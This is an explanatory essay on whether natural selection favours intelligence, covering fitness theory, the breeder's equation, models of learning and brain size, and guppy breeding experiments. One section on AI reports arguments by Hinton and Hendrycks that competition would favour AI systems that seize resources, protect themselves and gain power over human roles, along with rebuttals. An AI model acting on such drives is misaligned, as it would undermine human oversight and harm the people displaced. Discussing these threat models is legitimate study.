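# Does evolution favour greater intelligence, and what would that show about AI?

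## What it means to say that evolution favours intelligence

Natural selection makes inherited traits more common over generations if they help organisms survive and reproduce. Intelligence, defined broadly enough to cover animals and machines, is the capacity to learn, remember, solve problems and reach goals in varied situations. Biologists and astronomers have disagreed for decades over whether natural selection tends to produce greater intelligence. The answer matters to research in artificial intelligence (AI) because some researchers use the history of life to predict how hard intelligent machines are to build and how they will behave.

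The usual argument is that clever animals find more food, escape more predators and cope better with change, so they leave more young. On this view, life becomes more intelligent over millions of years, and AI will too, because it also develops under competition. The astronomer Carl Sagan gave a well-known statement of the biological part in *The SETI Debate*, his exchange with the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr about the search for extraterrestrial civilisations. Sagan wrote that "other things being equal, it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and saw an overall trend towards intelligence in the fossil record. Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for such civilisations in 1960, held a stronger version, which Lineweaver (2007) reports in *Paleontological Tests* from a conversation with him. Drake held that brains have grown steadily in all varieties of animals, and that mass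 extinctions may even have hastened the growth, since animals with better brains were more able to save themselves.

Mayr thought that life on Earth refuted Sagan's principle. Bacteria, fungi and plants never became smart. Of the 28 or more phyla, the broadest groups into which zoologists divide animals, he counted one in which intelligence had evolved, the chordates, and he was doubtful about octopuses and their relatives. Sagan replied that ancient microbes were our ancestors, so their line did evolve intelligence. Lineweaver sides with Mayr on this point. He argues that the relevant microbes are those that split from our lineage, and that they have kept evolving for about three billion years without getting any smarter.

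The two men were partly addressing different questions. Intelligence can help an individual animal survive and reproduce even if most lineages never evolve more of it, and neither fact is enough to determine how likely a species that builds radio telescopes is to evolve. The usual argument combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. *Cleverer individuals leave more offspring.* This is a claim about populations. Researchers can test it by measuring cognition in many identified animals and then following how long each one lives and how many young it raises.
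2. *Lineages tend to become more intelligent.* Fossils and comparisons among living species bear on this. One lineage that rose, such as our own, is weak evidence, because a general tendency should also show in lineages that nobody picked out for their large brains.
3. *High intelligence was likely to evolve.* What matters here is how often it arose separately, how long it took, and how much the lineages concerned already had in common. Our own existence tells us less than it seems to, since only a planet that has produced observers has anyone on it to ask the question.
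4. *AI systems will be pushed the same way.* Biology cannot settle this alone. The evidence has to come from how engineers train AI systems, which systems companies keep and copy, and what those choices reward.

### Fitness and the conditions for selection

Fitness is an individual's expected contribution of offspring to later generations, so a clever animal that lightning kills young was still fit if animals like it usually do well. If "fittest" only meant "those that survived", Herbert Spencer's claim that the fittest survive, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on fitness traces to 1864, would be true by definition.

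Biologists also distinguish absolute from relative fitness. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues, 2025) defines absolute fitness as the number of offspring an individual contributes to the next generation, and relative fitness as how that individual compares with others in its population. A trait spreads when its carriers have higher relative fitness, but the population lasts only if absolute fitness averages at least one. Selection can therefore favour the most intelligent members of a species even while the species is dying out.

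Counting offspring leaves out how quickly organisms reproduce. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) imagines two types of organism that both reproduce by splitting in two, type A after one day and type B after two. Every individual leaves two offspring, but after ten days one A has 1,024 descendants and one B has 32. Greater intelligence may come with slower maturation, and animals that take longer to grow up can become outnumbered by faster-maturing ones even if each individual has as many offspring.

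The standard account of when selection operates comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. In his 1978 version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry, natural selection occurs whenever individuals differ from one another, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. These conditions don't require genes or cells, so writers have been able to apply them to culture and, more recently, to software. They can also be met when humans do the selecting, since, as Godfrey-Smith points out, the standard summaries don't distinguish between natural and artificial selection.

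Lewontin's conditions do not determine which way a population will change, and a population can meet them without changing at all. The encyclopedia entry gives an example from the philosopher Samir Okasha that can be adapted to intelligence. Suppose some clever parents have large families of ordinary children, while others have small families of clever children. Cleverness then correlates with family size, and children resemble their parents on average, but the population need not become any cleverer.

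Selection can also keep a population from changing. Directional selection favours more or less of a trait, while stabilising selection favours an intermediate value over both extremes. People who say that evolution favours intelligence usually mean that there is lasting directional selection for more of it, which is a much stronger claim than that intelligence is useful. Hearts, for example, are useful, but selection does not keep making them larger.

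In *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, Cauchoix and Chaine (2016) find good evidence that cognition meets one of the three conditions, variation between individuals. They cite a meta-analysis of three common tests in which, for the species with the largest samples, individual success ranged almost continuously from 25 to 100 per cent. Part of that spread reflects age, sex and experience, however. Inheritance is harder to show, because parents and young share surroundings as well as genes. An effect on fitness is the hardest to show, because most studies use a stand-in, such as survival over a few seasons, that can mislead. Cauchoix and Chaine note that in humans, general intelligence is associated with better health and survival but not necessarily with having more children who themselves reproduce.

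### The breeder's equation

A simple formula connects selection in one generation with change in the next:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the average of the trait among parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring, minus the average in the whole population. h², the heritability, is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences whose effects add up and pass to offspring. It lies between 0 and 1. R, the response, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next.

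If heritability is 0.3 and the selection differential is 0.1 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of the typical spread among individuals), the average would rise by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 standard deviations per generation. On a scale like that of human IQ tests, where one standard deviation is 15 points, that is just under half a point.

This is too small a change for a short field study to detect, but if nothing else changed, 100 generations would move the average by three standard deviations, to a level that roughly one individual in 700 reached at the start. Even selection this modest would transform a species in very little geological time. So where a trait has barely changed for millions of years, either such selection was absent or something stopped its effects from accumulating.

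R is zero if either factor is zero, so even strong selection changes nothing when the differences are not heritable. Sol and colleagues warn that noisy tests make heritability look too low, because hunger and fear add variation that is not genetic. Shared upbringing, or habits that the young copy from their parents, can make it look too high.

### Why an individual advantage may not become a trend

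Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, list higher energy use and slower maturation as drawbacks of intelligence. They add that very dangerous environments reduce the value of learning, since an animal that will probably die soon has little time to use what it learns. If each further improvement brings a smaller benefit and the drawbacks keep growing, more intelligence eventually stops giving a net advantage. A population at that point still depends on its intelligence, but individuals well above or below the optimum do badly, so the average stays about the same.

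Selection on intelligence can also change direction as conditions change. A good memory may determine which animals survive a harsh winter but waste energy in a mild one. If the selection differential is +0.1 in one generation and −0.1 in the next, the breeder's equation gives no net change. Sol and colleagues note that most studies of cognition and fitness last two or three years, which is short enough to record selection in one direction and miss the reversal, or to miss the rare disaster that causes most of the selection.

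Selection acts on whole animals, so if the genes behind better learning also affect body size or social rank, selection on those traits can improve learning, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Behaviour may also weaken selection. Animals can move to habitats that suit them, which biologists call the Bogert effect, and in social species slow learners can benefit from the discoveries of quick ones. Sol and colleagues say there are too few studies to tell how much any of this matters in practice.

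By the same reasoning, if a study does not find that cleverer animals leave more young today, that is evidence against current directional selection but much weaker evidence about past selection. Past selection may have removed most of the variation in a trait that is vital to survival, and a field study will then find no link between the trait and survival even though selection produced the trait. A study may also find no link when the challenges animals face are well within the species' abilities, because every individual solves them.

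### What counts as intelligence

"Intelligence" means different things in different claims. A field biologist who asks whether cleverer birds survive better may be testing memory for hidden seeds. Palaeontologists infer intelligence from skulls. Sagan called a species intelligent if it could build and operate radio telescopes. Evidence that evolution favours memory for hidden seeds is weak evidence that it favours the ability to build radio telescopes, unless someone can show how the first ability leads to the second.

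Cognitive performance, how well an individual does on a specific test, is the narrowest of these measures. The tests tap different functions, such as perception, memory, attention and the ability to drop a habit that has stopped working, which need not improve together. In pheasants, according to work that Sol and colleagues cite, learning to tell cues apart and holding back an impulse are both moderately heritable but have only a reduced genetic correlation with each other, so selection for one would not necessarily improve the other much.

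General problem-solving is closer to what most people mean by intelligence. Researchers try to measure it by giving animals several tests and combining the scores, but the total depends on which tests they choose. Boldness and a suitable beak also help with practical puzzles, such as getting food out of a closed box. Brain size is easier to measure, and researchers can estimate it for extinct animals from their skulls. They usually compare it with the size they would expect for the animal's body. But brain size is a measure of tissue, and researchers have to show separately that it is linked with any particular ability.

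Comparisons across species make these problems worse, because species differ in their bodies, senses and fears. Pigeons can master complex tasks, but they learn more slowly than crows and generalise less well to new problems. Comparing species that live side by side removes some differences of habitat. Sol and colleagues describe a study of five bird species that feed together in Barbados, in which grackles and bullfinches beat pigeons and doves on every task, both in the wild and in captivity. However, the tasks included reactions to unfamiliar objects, so differences in fear may explain some of the gap.

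Human intelligence may not be clearly distinct from that of other animals. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) points to tool use in crows and gaze-following in wolves and dogs, and questions whether human-like intelligence is distinctive enough to need its own explanation. If the difference is one of degree, the number of times high intelligence has evolved depends on how much intelligence counts as high.

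Definitions of machine intelligence have a similar weakness. Shulman and Bostrom define human-level AI as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. They did not expect machines to be at human level in every field, because software already far outperformed people in many fields when they wrote. A single scale of intelligence fits such systems badly, as it does crows and pigeons.

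### Uses of the argument about AI

The oldest use of the claim that evolution favours intelligence is to argue that human-level AI is feasible. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers can probably do so too, and before long. Shulman and Bostrom show that this argument depends on an unstated assumption that human intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to reach. The argument therefore relies on the claim that high intelligence was likely to evolve, but it does not require AI systems to compete or reproduce.

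In a debate with Hanson and others over whether AI would advance gradually or in a sudden leap, Eliezer Yudkowsky cited the evolution of human brains as a precedent for the leap. But the idea of a runaway process does not depend on biology. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers takes it from the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that machines better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines.

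A third group of writers asks what AI systems will want. Noema magazine reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks competition among superintelligent systems would reward those that grab the most resources and protect themselves. Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among companies and militaries will spread AI systems that take over human roles and gain power. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, disputes that market competition would give AI the drives of evolved animals. This dispute depends on whether Lewontin's conditions hold among AI systems and which traits then lead to more copies, and hardly at all on whether brains grew over the past 200 million years.

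A separate analogy, about goals, often appears in the same discussions. The argument is that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but humans want other things, so AI systems will not share the goals their developers trained them for. The forum essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* criticises this reasoning on several grounds, one being that evolution shapes a genome, which must then grow a brain, whereas training shapes the AI system itself. The strength of this analogy does not depend on whether intelligence has ever benefited any animal.

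## Models of when learning and large brains pay

Biologists use mathematical models and computer simulations to work out what would happen to a trait under stated conditions. A model cannot show that those conditions ever held in nature. But evolution favours intelligence only under some conditions, and biologists have to specify which ones when they build a model.

### When learning beats an inherited preference

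An animal can inherit a response to its surroundings or learn one. In 1991 the biologist David Stephens modelled when natural selection would favour learning. According to Bergman and Feldman's *On the Evolution of Learning* (1994), he concluded that learning has the advantage where conditions change between generations but stay regular within a generation. If conditions never changed, selection could build the right response into the genes and spare the animal the effort of learning it. If they changed from hour to hour, what an animal learned in the morning would be useless by the afternoon.

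Suppose an animal makes 20 choices in its life between two kinds of fruit, only one of which is nourishing. A learner guesses on the first four choices and gets half of them right. After that it always chooses correctly, so it makes 2 + 16 = 18 good choices. The brain tissue it needs for learning uses as much energy as two good choices provide, which leaves a net score of 16. An animal with an inherited preference that is right with probability p doesn't need this tissue and scores 20p on average. Learning does better when 20p is less than 16, so p must be below 0.8.

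The value of p depends on how well the parents' environment predicts that of their young. Suppose the young scatter, and the fruit that nourished their parents is the nourishing one in nine out of ten places where they settle. An inherited preference then scores 18 and beats learning. If that fruit is the nourishing one in only half of those places, the inherited preference scores 10 and learning is much better.

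The benefit of learning also depends on how long the animal lives and how often conditions change during its life. For each choice the animal makes, the table keeps the upkeep at a tenth of the benefit of a good choice. It also assumes that the learner goes back to guessing whenever conditions change.

| Conditions | Learner's good choices | After upkeep | Learning pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
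| 20 choices, no change | 18 | 16 | 0.80 |
| 20 choices, one change halfway | 16 | 14 | 0.70 |
| 20 choices, a change after every fourth | 10 | 8 | 0.40 |
| 8 choices, no change | 6 | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| 100 choices, no change | 98 | 88 | 0.88 |

When conditions change after every fourth choice, the learner does worse than an animal that picks at random, because its brain uses resources but its choices are no better than guesses. Learning also benefits an animal less if it makes only 8 choices in its life than if it makes 100.

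In an environment like Stephens's, selection can favour learning without favouring ever better learning. A learner that needs two guesses makes 19 good choices, one more than a learner that needs four. A learner that needs a single guess averages 19.5, and no learner can make more than 20. If the extra brain tissue needed to cut the guesses from four to two lowers fitness by more than one good choice raises it, selection will keep the slower learner.

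Later models agree less on how much learning should evolve. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (2024) reports that researchers generally agree that learning helps animals deal with change, but still debate which aspects of change matter. In the simulations of *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (2024), once learning had evolved, neither lifespan nor the pattern of change much affected how fast the animals learned. The same paper describes two earlier models that disagree about the effect of lifespan. In Eliassen and colleagues' model, animals with shorter expected lives should invest less in learning, as in the table. In Liedtke and Fromhage's model, learning shortens the time an animal needs to handle each food item, and investment should be highest for short and intermediate lives.

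### The energy cost of a brain

The upkeep in the fruit example was an invented number, but real brains do use a lot of energy. *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) cites earlier figures that the human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012) reports that the brain uses 25 per cent of the body's glucose and 20 per cent of its oxygen, and receives 15 per cent of the blood that the heart pumps.

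Brain tissue takes roughly ten times as much energy to maintain as the same weight of most other body tissue. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, uses an estimate of 313 megajoules per kilogram a year for brain tissue and 30 for the body's other non-reproductive tissue. At that rate, a 1.3-kilogram brain needs about 407 megajoules a year, or some 270 kilocalories a day, whether or not the person is solving problems.

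Growing a large brain also takes energy. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, points out that the human brain stops growing by about age ten, long before the body matures, and that researchers have proposed this early, energy-intensive growth as the reason children's bodies grow so slowly. Children therefore stay small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer than young apes do, and the benefits of a larger brain have to make up for this later in life.

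Biologists have given two main accounts of how animals supply the energy a large brain needs. In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler argued that our ancestors offset the energy demands of larger brains with smaller guts. Digestive tissue also uses a lot of energy, and a richer, more digestible diet would have let the gut shrink and released energy for the brain. If this trade-off were general, mammals with large brains for their size should have small guts. Navarrete and colleagues looked for this pattern across mammals in 2011 and did not find it. The trade-off may still have occurred in humans, but the mammal data remove the main reason to treat it as a rule.

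Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik proposed instead that larger brains usually make animals grow and reproduce more slowly, unless the animals can find more energy. A female that gives birth every two years for ten years has five young. If feeding larger-brained young stretches the interval to three years, she must breed for fifteen years to have as many. Her larger brain must therefore improve her survival, or that of her young, for her to leave as many surviving offspring. Even then, lineages that reproduce sooner may outnumber hers because they multiply faster, as in Godfrey-Smith's example of the two splitting organisms. Experimenters have since bred guppies for larger brains and measured some of the disadvantages directly.

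### Competition and cooperation as sources of pressure

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis holds that primates evolved large brains largely by competing with members of their own groups through deception, alliances and similar tactics. Rivals become harder to outwit as they get cleverer. If they keep improving, the gains from greater intelligence have no fixed limit, so intelligence could in principle escalate. Fruit does not become harder to choose as animals get better at choosing it, and in the fruit example no learner could gain more than two further good choices.

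Gavrilets and Vose tested whether this reasoning works in a simulated population of 50 to 150 individuals. In their model, inherited learning ability determines how easily a male picks up a social strategy from others, and inherited cerebral capacity determines how many strategies he can hold. Higher levels of either trait lower the chance of surviving to adulthood, but males with more strategies, or more effective ones, win more contests with other males and father more young. A male who wins every contest can fertilise 5, 10 or 20 females, depending on the settings.

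The simulations started with learning ability and brain capacity at zero, and both barely changed for thousands of generations. Each trait is useless without the other, because a brain must be able to both learn strategies and store them, and neither trait helps unless somebody nearby has a strategy to copy. A mutation in one trait alone therefore only lowered survival. With realistic settings, it typically took 5,000 to 25,000 generations for both traits to appear together and last long enough to be beneficial. Both then rose quickly, reaching substantial levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations, or about 115,000 to 230,000 years at 23 years a generation.

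Learning ability stopped rising when the loss of survival cancelled the gain in mating. Cerebral capacity kept rising until it was at or near the maximum that Gavrilets and Vose had written into the program, so the level it reached is weak evidence about real brains. The loss of survival was also mild, since by their formula an individual with both traits at their maximum still had 78 per cent of the survival chance of one with neither. Capacity also depended on how many females the most successful male mated with. In one set of runs, cutting his share from 20 females to 5 lowered average capacity from 57.0 to 47.5 out of a possible 64.

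As brains grew larger and could hold more strategies, the average complexity of the strategies in circulation fell. Complex strategies gave males a bigger advantage, but they were harder to learn, so simple ones spread faster and replaced them.

The model also does not show that the strategies were Machiavellian. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (2020) uses it to illustrate the broader idea that any skill, toolmaking as well as deceit, could drive brain growth if it is mentally demanding, needs accurate copying from others and helps its bearer to reproduce. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, object that if group life mainly means being exploited by one's companions, it is unclear why primates would live in close groups at all. The Machiavellian hypothesis does fit the finding that, among primates,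 deception is more frequent in species with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain.

McNally and colleagues studied cooperation among 50 simulated individuals. Each had an artificial neural network, a program of connected units loosely based on nerve cells, which decided whether to cooperate with a partner over repeated rounds. In one game, the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators scored 6 points each and two defectors scored 2 each. If only one player cooperated, the defector scored 7 and the cooperator 1. In the other, the snowdrift game, a player whose partner defected did better by cooperating than by defecting too. The researchers measured intelligence by the number of units inside a network, and subtracted a penalty that depended on this number from the individual's fitness.

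Extra units let a network remember its partner's behaviour and respond to it. Over 50,000 generations the population evolved strategies resembling tit-for-tat, in which a player copies its partner's last move, although nobody had programmed them in. Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was becoming more common, because a network that could tell partners apart could cooperate with the cooperators and avoid exploitation by the rest. In the snowdrift game, selection for intelligence also grew stronger as these responsive strategies spread, which an arms race requires. In the prisoner's dilemma this happened only when at least half of all acts were cooperative. The correlations were modest, between about 0.2 and 0.55.

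The penalty on size and a cap of 20 internal units limited how large the networks could become. The escalation also weakened as cooperation spread. When nearly everyone cooperates, a tiny network that always cooperates scores about as well as a large one that keeps track of its partners, and it avoids the penalty. Unconditional cooperators therefore spread, defectors and less cooperative responsive strategies exploit them, and cooperation collapses until responsive cooperators can rebuild it. Selection for intelligence rises and falls with this cycle. McNally and colleagues add that close kinship may hinder the evolution of intelligence, since relatives may cooperate unconditionally without needing to keep track of one another.

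### Predicting brain size in kilograms

In both social simulations, the researchers chose the penalty for intelligence themselves, so the results show that social pressure can increase intelligence but not whether it could produce a brain as large as ours. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) put measured energy requirements into their model so that it would give brain and body sizes in kilograms.

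The model follows females from birth. Each divides her energy for growth between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. The way females divide this energy at each age evolves. A female's brain uses part of its energy to learn and remember skills, which help her obtain more energy to spend on growth and offspring. She faces four types of challenge in obtaining energy: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, against another individual, and with a partner against another pair.

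González-Forero and Gardner searched for the mixture of challenges that gave the best match to modern women in their model. It had about 60 per cent solitary challenges against nature, 30 per cent cooperative ones, 10 per cent competition between pairs and almost no competition between individuals. With that mixture, adults in the model evolved brains of 1.28 kilograms, compared with an observed 1.31.

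In the model, ecological challenges enlarge the brain, while cooperative ones shrink it, because a female who can rely on her partner's skills needs less brain tissue of her own, which takes a lot of energy to maintain. The percentages therefore don't measure how much each kind of challenge enlarged our brains. A female who faces only ecological challenges evolves a brain of Neanderthal size, larger than ours, and the 30 per cent of cooperative challenges is included to bring the predicted size down to ours.

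Competition between individuals also failed to produce human proportions. Under some settings, it gave brains that were too large on bodies that were too small. In others, rivals became so good at taking energy that a large brain was no longer worth growing, and females did better by reproducing early instead. Brain size then cycled or collapsed. McElreath explains that ecological challenges differ because nature does not evolve better defences when a forager becomes more skilful, so she keeps the benefit.

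This result need not contradict the two social simulations, because the models use "competition" and "cooperation" for different situations. Gavrilets and Vose's males compete for shares of the matings, and females give birth at the same rate however fierce the contests are. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, competitors fight over the energy that builds brains, so an arms race can use up the energy it depends on. When McNally and colleagues' networks cooperate, they need intelligence to avoid being exploited by partners, whereas González-Forero and Gardner's partners pool their skills and never have to work out whom to trust. González-Forero and Gardner's negative result is therefore evidence against competition for food as the cause of our large brains, and weaker evidence against competition for mates or the need to detect cheats.

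Whatever the mixture of challenges, human-sized brains also required the benefit of additional skill to fall off slowly, so that young people who already had many skills could still gain a good deal from learning others. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could explain this slow decline, since a child can go on learning from the knowledge that earlier generations have accumulated. But they assumed the decline was slow rather than modelling how culture might make it so, and McElreath calls any connection with the cultural explanation speculative.

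The close match to adult brain and body size is not an independent test of the model either, because the researchers chose the proportions of challenges that reproduced those two numbers. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) explains where the other settings came from. Twelve are based on measurements, including mortality and the energy that tissues need. Five, including the energy needed for learning and the rate at which its benefits diminish, were adjusted by hand until growth in the model roughly matched real growth. The model also produces a long childhood and an adolescence at about the right ages, but this is only partly a prediction because of the adjustments made by hand.

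### Brain growth as a by-product

The 2018 version of the model gave only the end point of evolution. González-Forero later simulated the whole path, starting with ancestors about the size of australopithecines, small-brained relatives of early humans. Under the conditions that gave the best match to modern humans, adult brain size increased from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, even though natural selection in this model does not act directly on brain size or skill.

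In the model, every individual has the same chance of surviving from one age to the next, and a female's fertility is proportional to the amount of mature ovarian follicles she has, the structures that release eggs. Direct selection therefore acts only on the follicles. Brain size changes because some mutations affect both traits, as this equation describes:

change in brain size = ι × Σ(L × β)

β is the effect on fitness of having more follicles at a particular age. L measures how closely inherited differences in brain size go together with differences in follicles at that age. The sum Σ runs over all ages, and ι reflects the supply of new mutations. If every L were zero, brain size would stay as it was, however strong the selection on fertility. The breeder's equation in the previous section links a trait's change to selection on that same trait, while here brain size changes through its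 connection with another one.

That connection comes from development. A mutation that directs more energy to the brain in childhood tends to leave a girl with fewer follicles early on. If the environment is demanding and the returns to learning diminish slowly, it also tends to leave her with more follicles later in life. González-Forero found that selection for fertility at those later ages increased brain size as a by-product.

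González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the human brain a spandrel in this model, using the evolutionary biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's term for a by-product of selection for something else. Intelligence can still have been useful, because skill in the model brings in energy, and energy supports reproduction. Over much of the simulated history, a larger brain raised fitness in this way. Biologists call the combined effect of all such routes total selection, and for brain size it was at first mostly positive. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles concede that the lack of direct selection is perhaps trivial in hindsight, since they had assumed that survival was constant and that only follicles determined fertility. If being clever also helped a woman to escape a leopard, the model would need direct selection on skill.

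The result also depends on ancestry, which matters more for the general claim about intelligence. Under the same conditions but with small-bodied ancestors, brains could shrink to nothing, because the link between brain size and later fertility became negative. Ancestors that faced only ecological challenges did not need large bodies to evolve large brains. The simulated population also stopped changing while total selection still favoured more skill, because no available change in how females divided their energy could raise fitness. A population can therefore fail to evolve more skill even when more skill would increase fitness.

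Some of the model's assumptions are unrealistic for humans. It contains only females, who reproduce by cloning, and mutations are so rare that each one spreads through the whole population before the next appears. An earlier study reached the opposite conclusion, that selection on brain size itself must have driven the expansion. That study assumed that selection on other traits was irrelevant, so each result depends a good deal on which traits could be under selection in the model.

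### Choosing between models

If a model produces a human-sized brain, its assumptions are sufficient to produce one, given the other settings, but they may not be necessary and may not describe what happened. González-Forero says his own work illustrates why human brain size could have evolved but has not established why it did.

Comparisons between living species can show that two traits occur together without showing which led to the other. If primates in larger groups have larger brains, group life may have favoured larger brains, or larger brains may have allowed the animals to live in larger groups. In a simulation, a researcher can change one condition and run the program again, which identifies causes within the simulation. The better the model matches evidence that its builders did not use to set it up, the more reason there is to think the same causes acted on our ancestors.

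The results on that test are mixed so far. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report that the model reaches the right adult brain and body sizes for six human species, but sometimes by an implausible path. Simulated *Homo habilis* brains swing between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling, and Neanderthal-sized brains appear earlier than they do in the fossil record. They want to compare many rival models with data on growth as well as adult size, because models that predict the same adult sizes may predict different growth during childhood. This has become practical because a run that used to take three or four days now takes three or four minutes, but they have not yet made the comparison.

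McElreath notes that the results depend on how quickly skills increase with age. Researchers have few measurements of this in people, and faster computers will not provide them. He also notes that González-Forero and Gardner set out to explain only human brains, so their findings have no clear bearing on why intelligence evolved in other species.

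## Breeding experiments on guppies and fruit flies

A model can show that larger brains would be advantageous under certain conditions, but biologists need real animals to find out whether they are. Comparing clever animals with dull ones is not enough, because clever birds that outlive dull ones may simply have grown up on better territories, which improved both their learning and their health. Comparisons between species have the same weakness, since species differ in many ways at once. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, a doctoral thesis on fruit flies, calls such inferences indirect because they rely on the pattern that evolution produced rather than on the process itself.

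Artificial selection avoids much of this problem. The experimenter takes animals from one stock, chooses which ones breed, and keeps all the resulting lines under the same conditions. After some generations the lines differ in the chosen trait, and the experimenter can check what else has changed. Small populations also drift apart by chance, so experimenters keep several independent lines for each treatment and look for differences that appear in all of them.

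Even selective breeding does not isolate a trait completely. Many genes affect several traits, so breeding for large brains may also change growth, colour or temperament. If the large-brained lines then have fewer young, the breeding caused the decline, but it may have done so through one of these other changes rather than through the larger brains themselves.

### Breeding for brain size

For *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy* (2013), Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues bred large-brained and small-brained lines of guppies from the descendants of wild fish caught in Trinidad. They began with three groups of 75 pairs. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two broods first. They then weighed the parents' brains and scored each by how far it was above or below the weight expected for a fish of that length. In each group,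 young from the 15 pairs with the highest combined scores founded a large-brained line, and young from the 15 pairs with the lowest founded a small-brained line.

After only two generations, the lines differed in relative brain size by 9.0 per cent in females and 7.7 per cent in males, according to *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*. By the fifth generation, they differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons. Body size stayed the same.

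An experiment like this also gives a direct estimate of heritability, h². In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and that of the population they came from, and R is the resulting change in the offspring's average. Researchers can measure both and calculate h². Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*, estimated it at 0.45 for males. Past selection had therefore not used up the inherited variation in brain size, and guppies could evolve larger brains quickly if larger brains gave them an overall advantage.

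Large brains came with drawbacks. Scientific American reported that large-brained males had guts 20 per cent smaller than those of small-brained males, that large-brained females had guts 8 per cent smaller, and that large-brained fish produced 19 per cent fewer offspring. The smaller guts fit Aiello and Wheeler's proposal that smaller guts free up energy for a larger brain, which the comparison across mammals had failed to support. But in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies and wanted similar experiments on mammals such as mice. The smaller guts also may not have caused the fall in offspring, because later tests found that large-brained guppies digest their food just as efficiently as small-brained ones when they have plenty of it.

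### Whether the large-brained fish were cleverer

The researchers tested whether guppies could learn to tell two symbols from four. At each feeding they put a card with two symbols at one end of the tank and a card with four at the other, and put food at only one end. After the fish had had time to learn which number went with food, the researchers showed the cards without food and recorded which end each fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often than small-brained females. Brain size made no detectable difference in males.

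The biologists Healy and Rowe doubted that the test had shown better learning. They suggested that small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, which would have left them no chance to connect the symbols with food, or that large-brained fish might have preferred one number from the start. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013), Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues replied that the fish got no food outside the sessions, so they must all have eaten. The researchers had also tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant difference in preference.

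The reply about feeding is strong. The reply about preference is weaker, because a clear difference among trained fish and an unclear one among untrained fish do not show that training had an effect. The researchers would have to compare the two results directly to show that.

Males had perhaps done badly because food was the wrong reward, since a male guppy's reproduction depends mainly on finding females, while a female's depends mainly on food. In the 2014 experiment, Kotrschal and colleagues therefore put a receptive female at the end of a maze with two dead ends. They sent 36 males through it once a day for two weeks. Over the last three days, large-brained males took 47 seconds on average to reach her, compared with 86 seconds for small-brained males. A male swimming at his normal top cruising speed could cover the direct route in 7.7 seconds, so differences in swimming ability probably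 do not explain the gap.

The evidence that large-brained males learned faster is weaker than the evidence that they were faster by the end. They started somewhat slower, though not significantly so, which left them more room to improve. If the first day's results are excluded, the difference in learning rate falls just short of statistical significance.

A larger brain did not help on every task. In serial reversal learning, an animal learns that one of two options brings a reward, then has to switch each time the experimenter swaps them. This is close to what most people mean by flexible intelligence. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports such a test on 96 females from the seventh generation, in which brain size did not predict how they went about learning.

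The guppy experiments are direct evidence about the effects of breeding for brain size but only indirect evidence about intelligence. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) found in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* that the large-brained and small-brained lines also differ in temperament. Large-brained fish explore more and have a weaker hormonal response to stress, and either difference could change how a fish performs in a test or reacts to a predator.

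### Survival among predators

Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, tested whether larger brains help guppies survive. They built six artificial streams with deep water at one end and shallow refuges at the other, and put 800 guppies in each, divided equally by sex and brain size. In the seventh week they added one pike cichlid, an ambush predator of guppies in the wild, to each stream. They counted the survivors every week until week 20.

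By then 50.2 per cent of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 43.6 per cent of the small-brained ones. Among males the figures were 38.3 and 40.0 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Predators are the most likely reason for the gap in survival between large-brained and small-brained females. Before the cichlids arrived, the two groups had died at similar rates. Food was plentiful, and the lines do not differ in body size or swimming speed. The researchers think large-brained females were better at avoiding the cichlids, perhaps because they needed less time near a predator to judge the danger. But the researchers did not systematically record the hunts, so the experiment does not show whether these females survived through better judgement or a difference in temperament.

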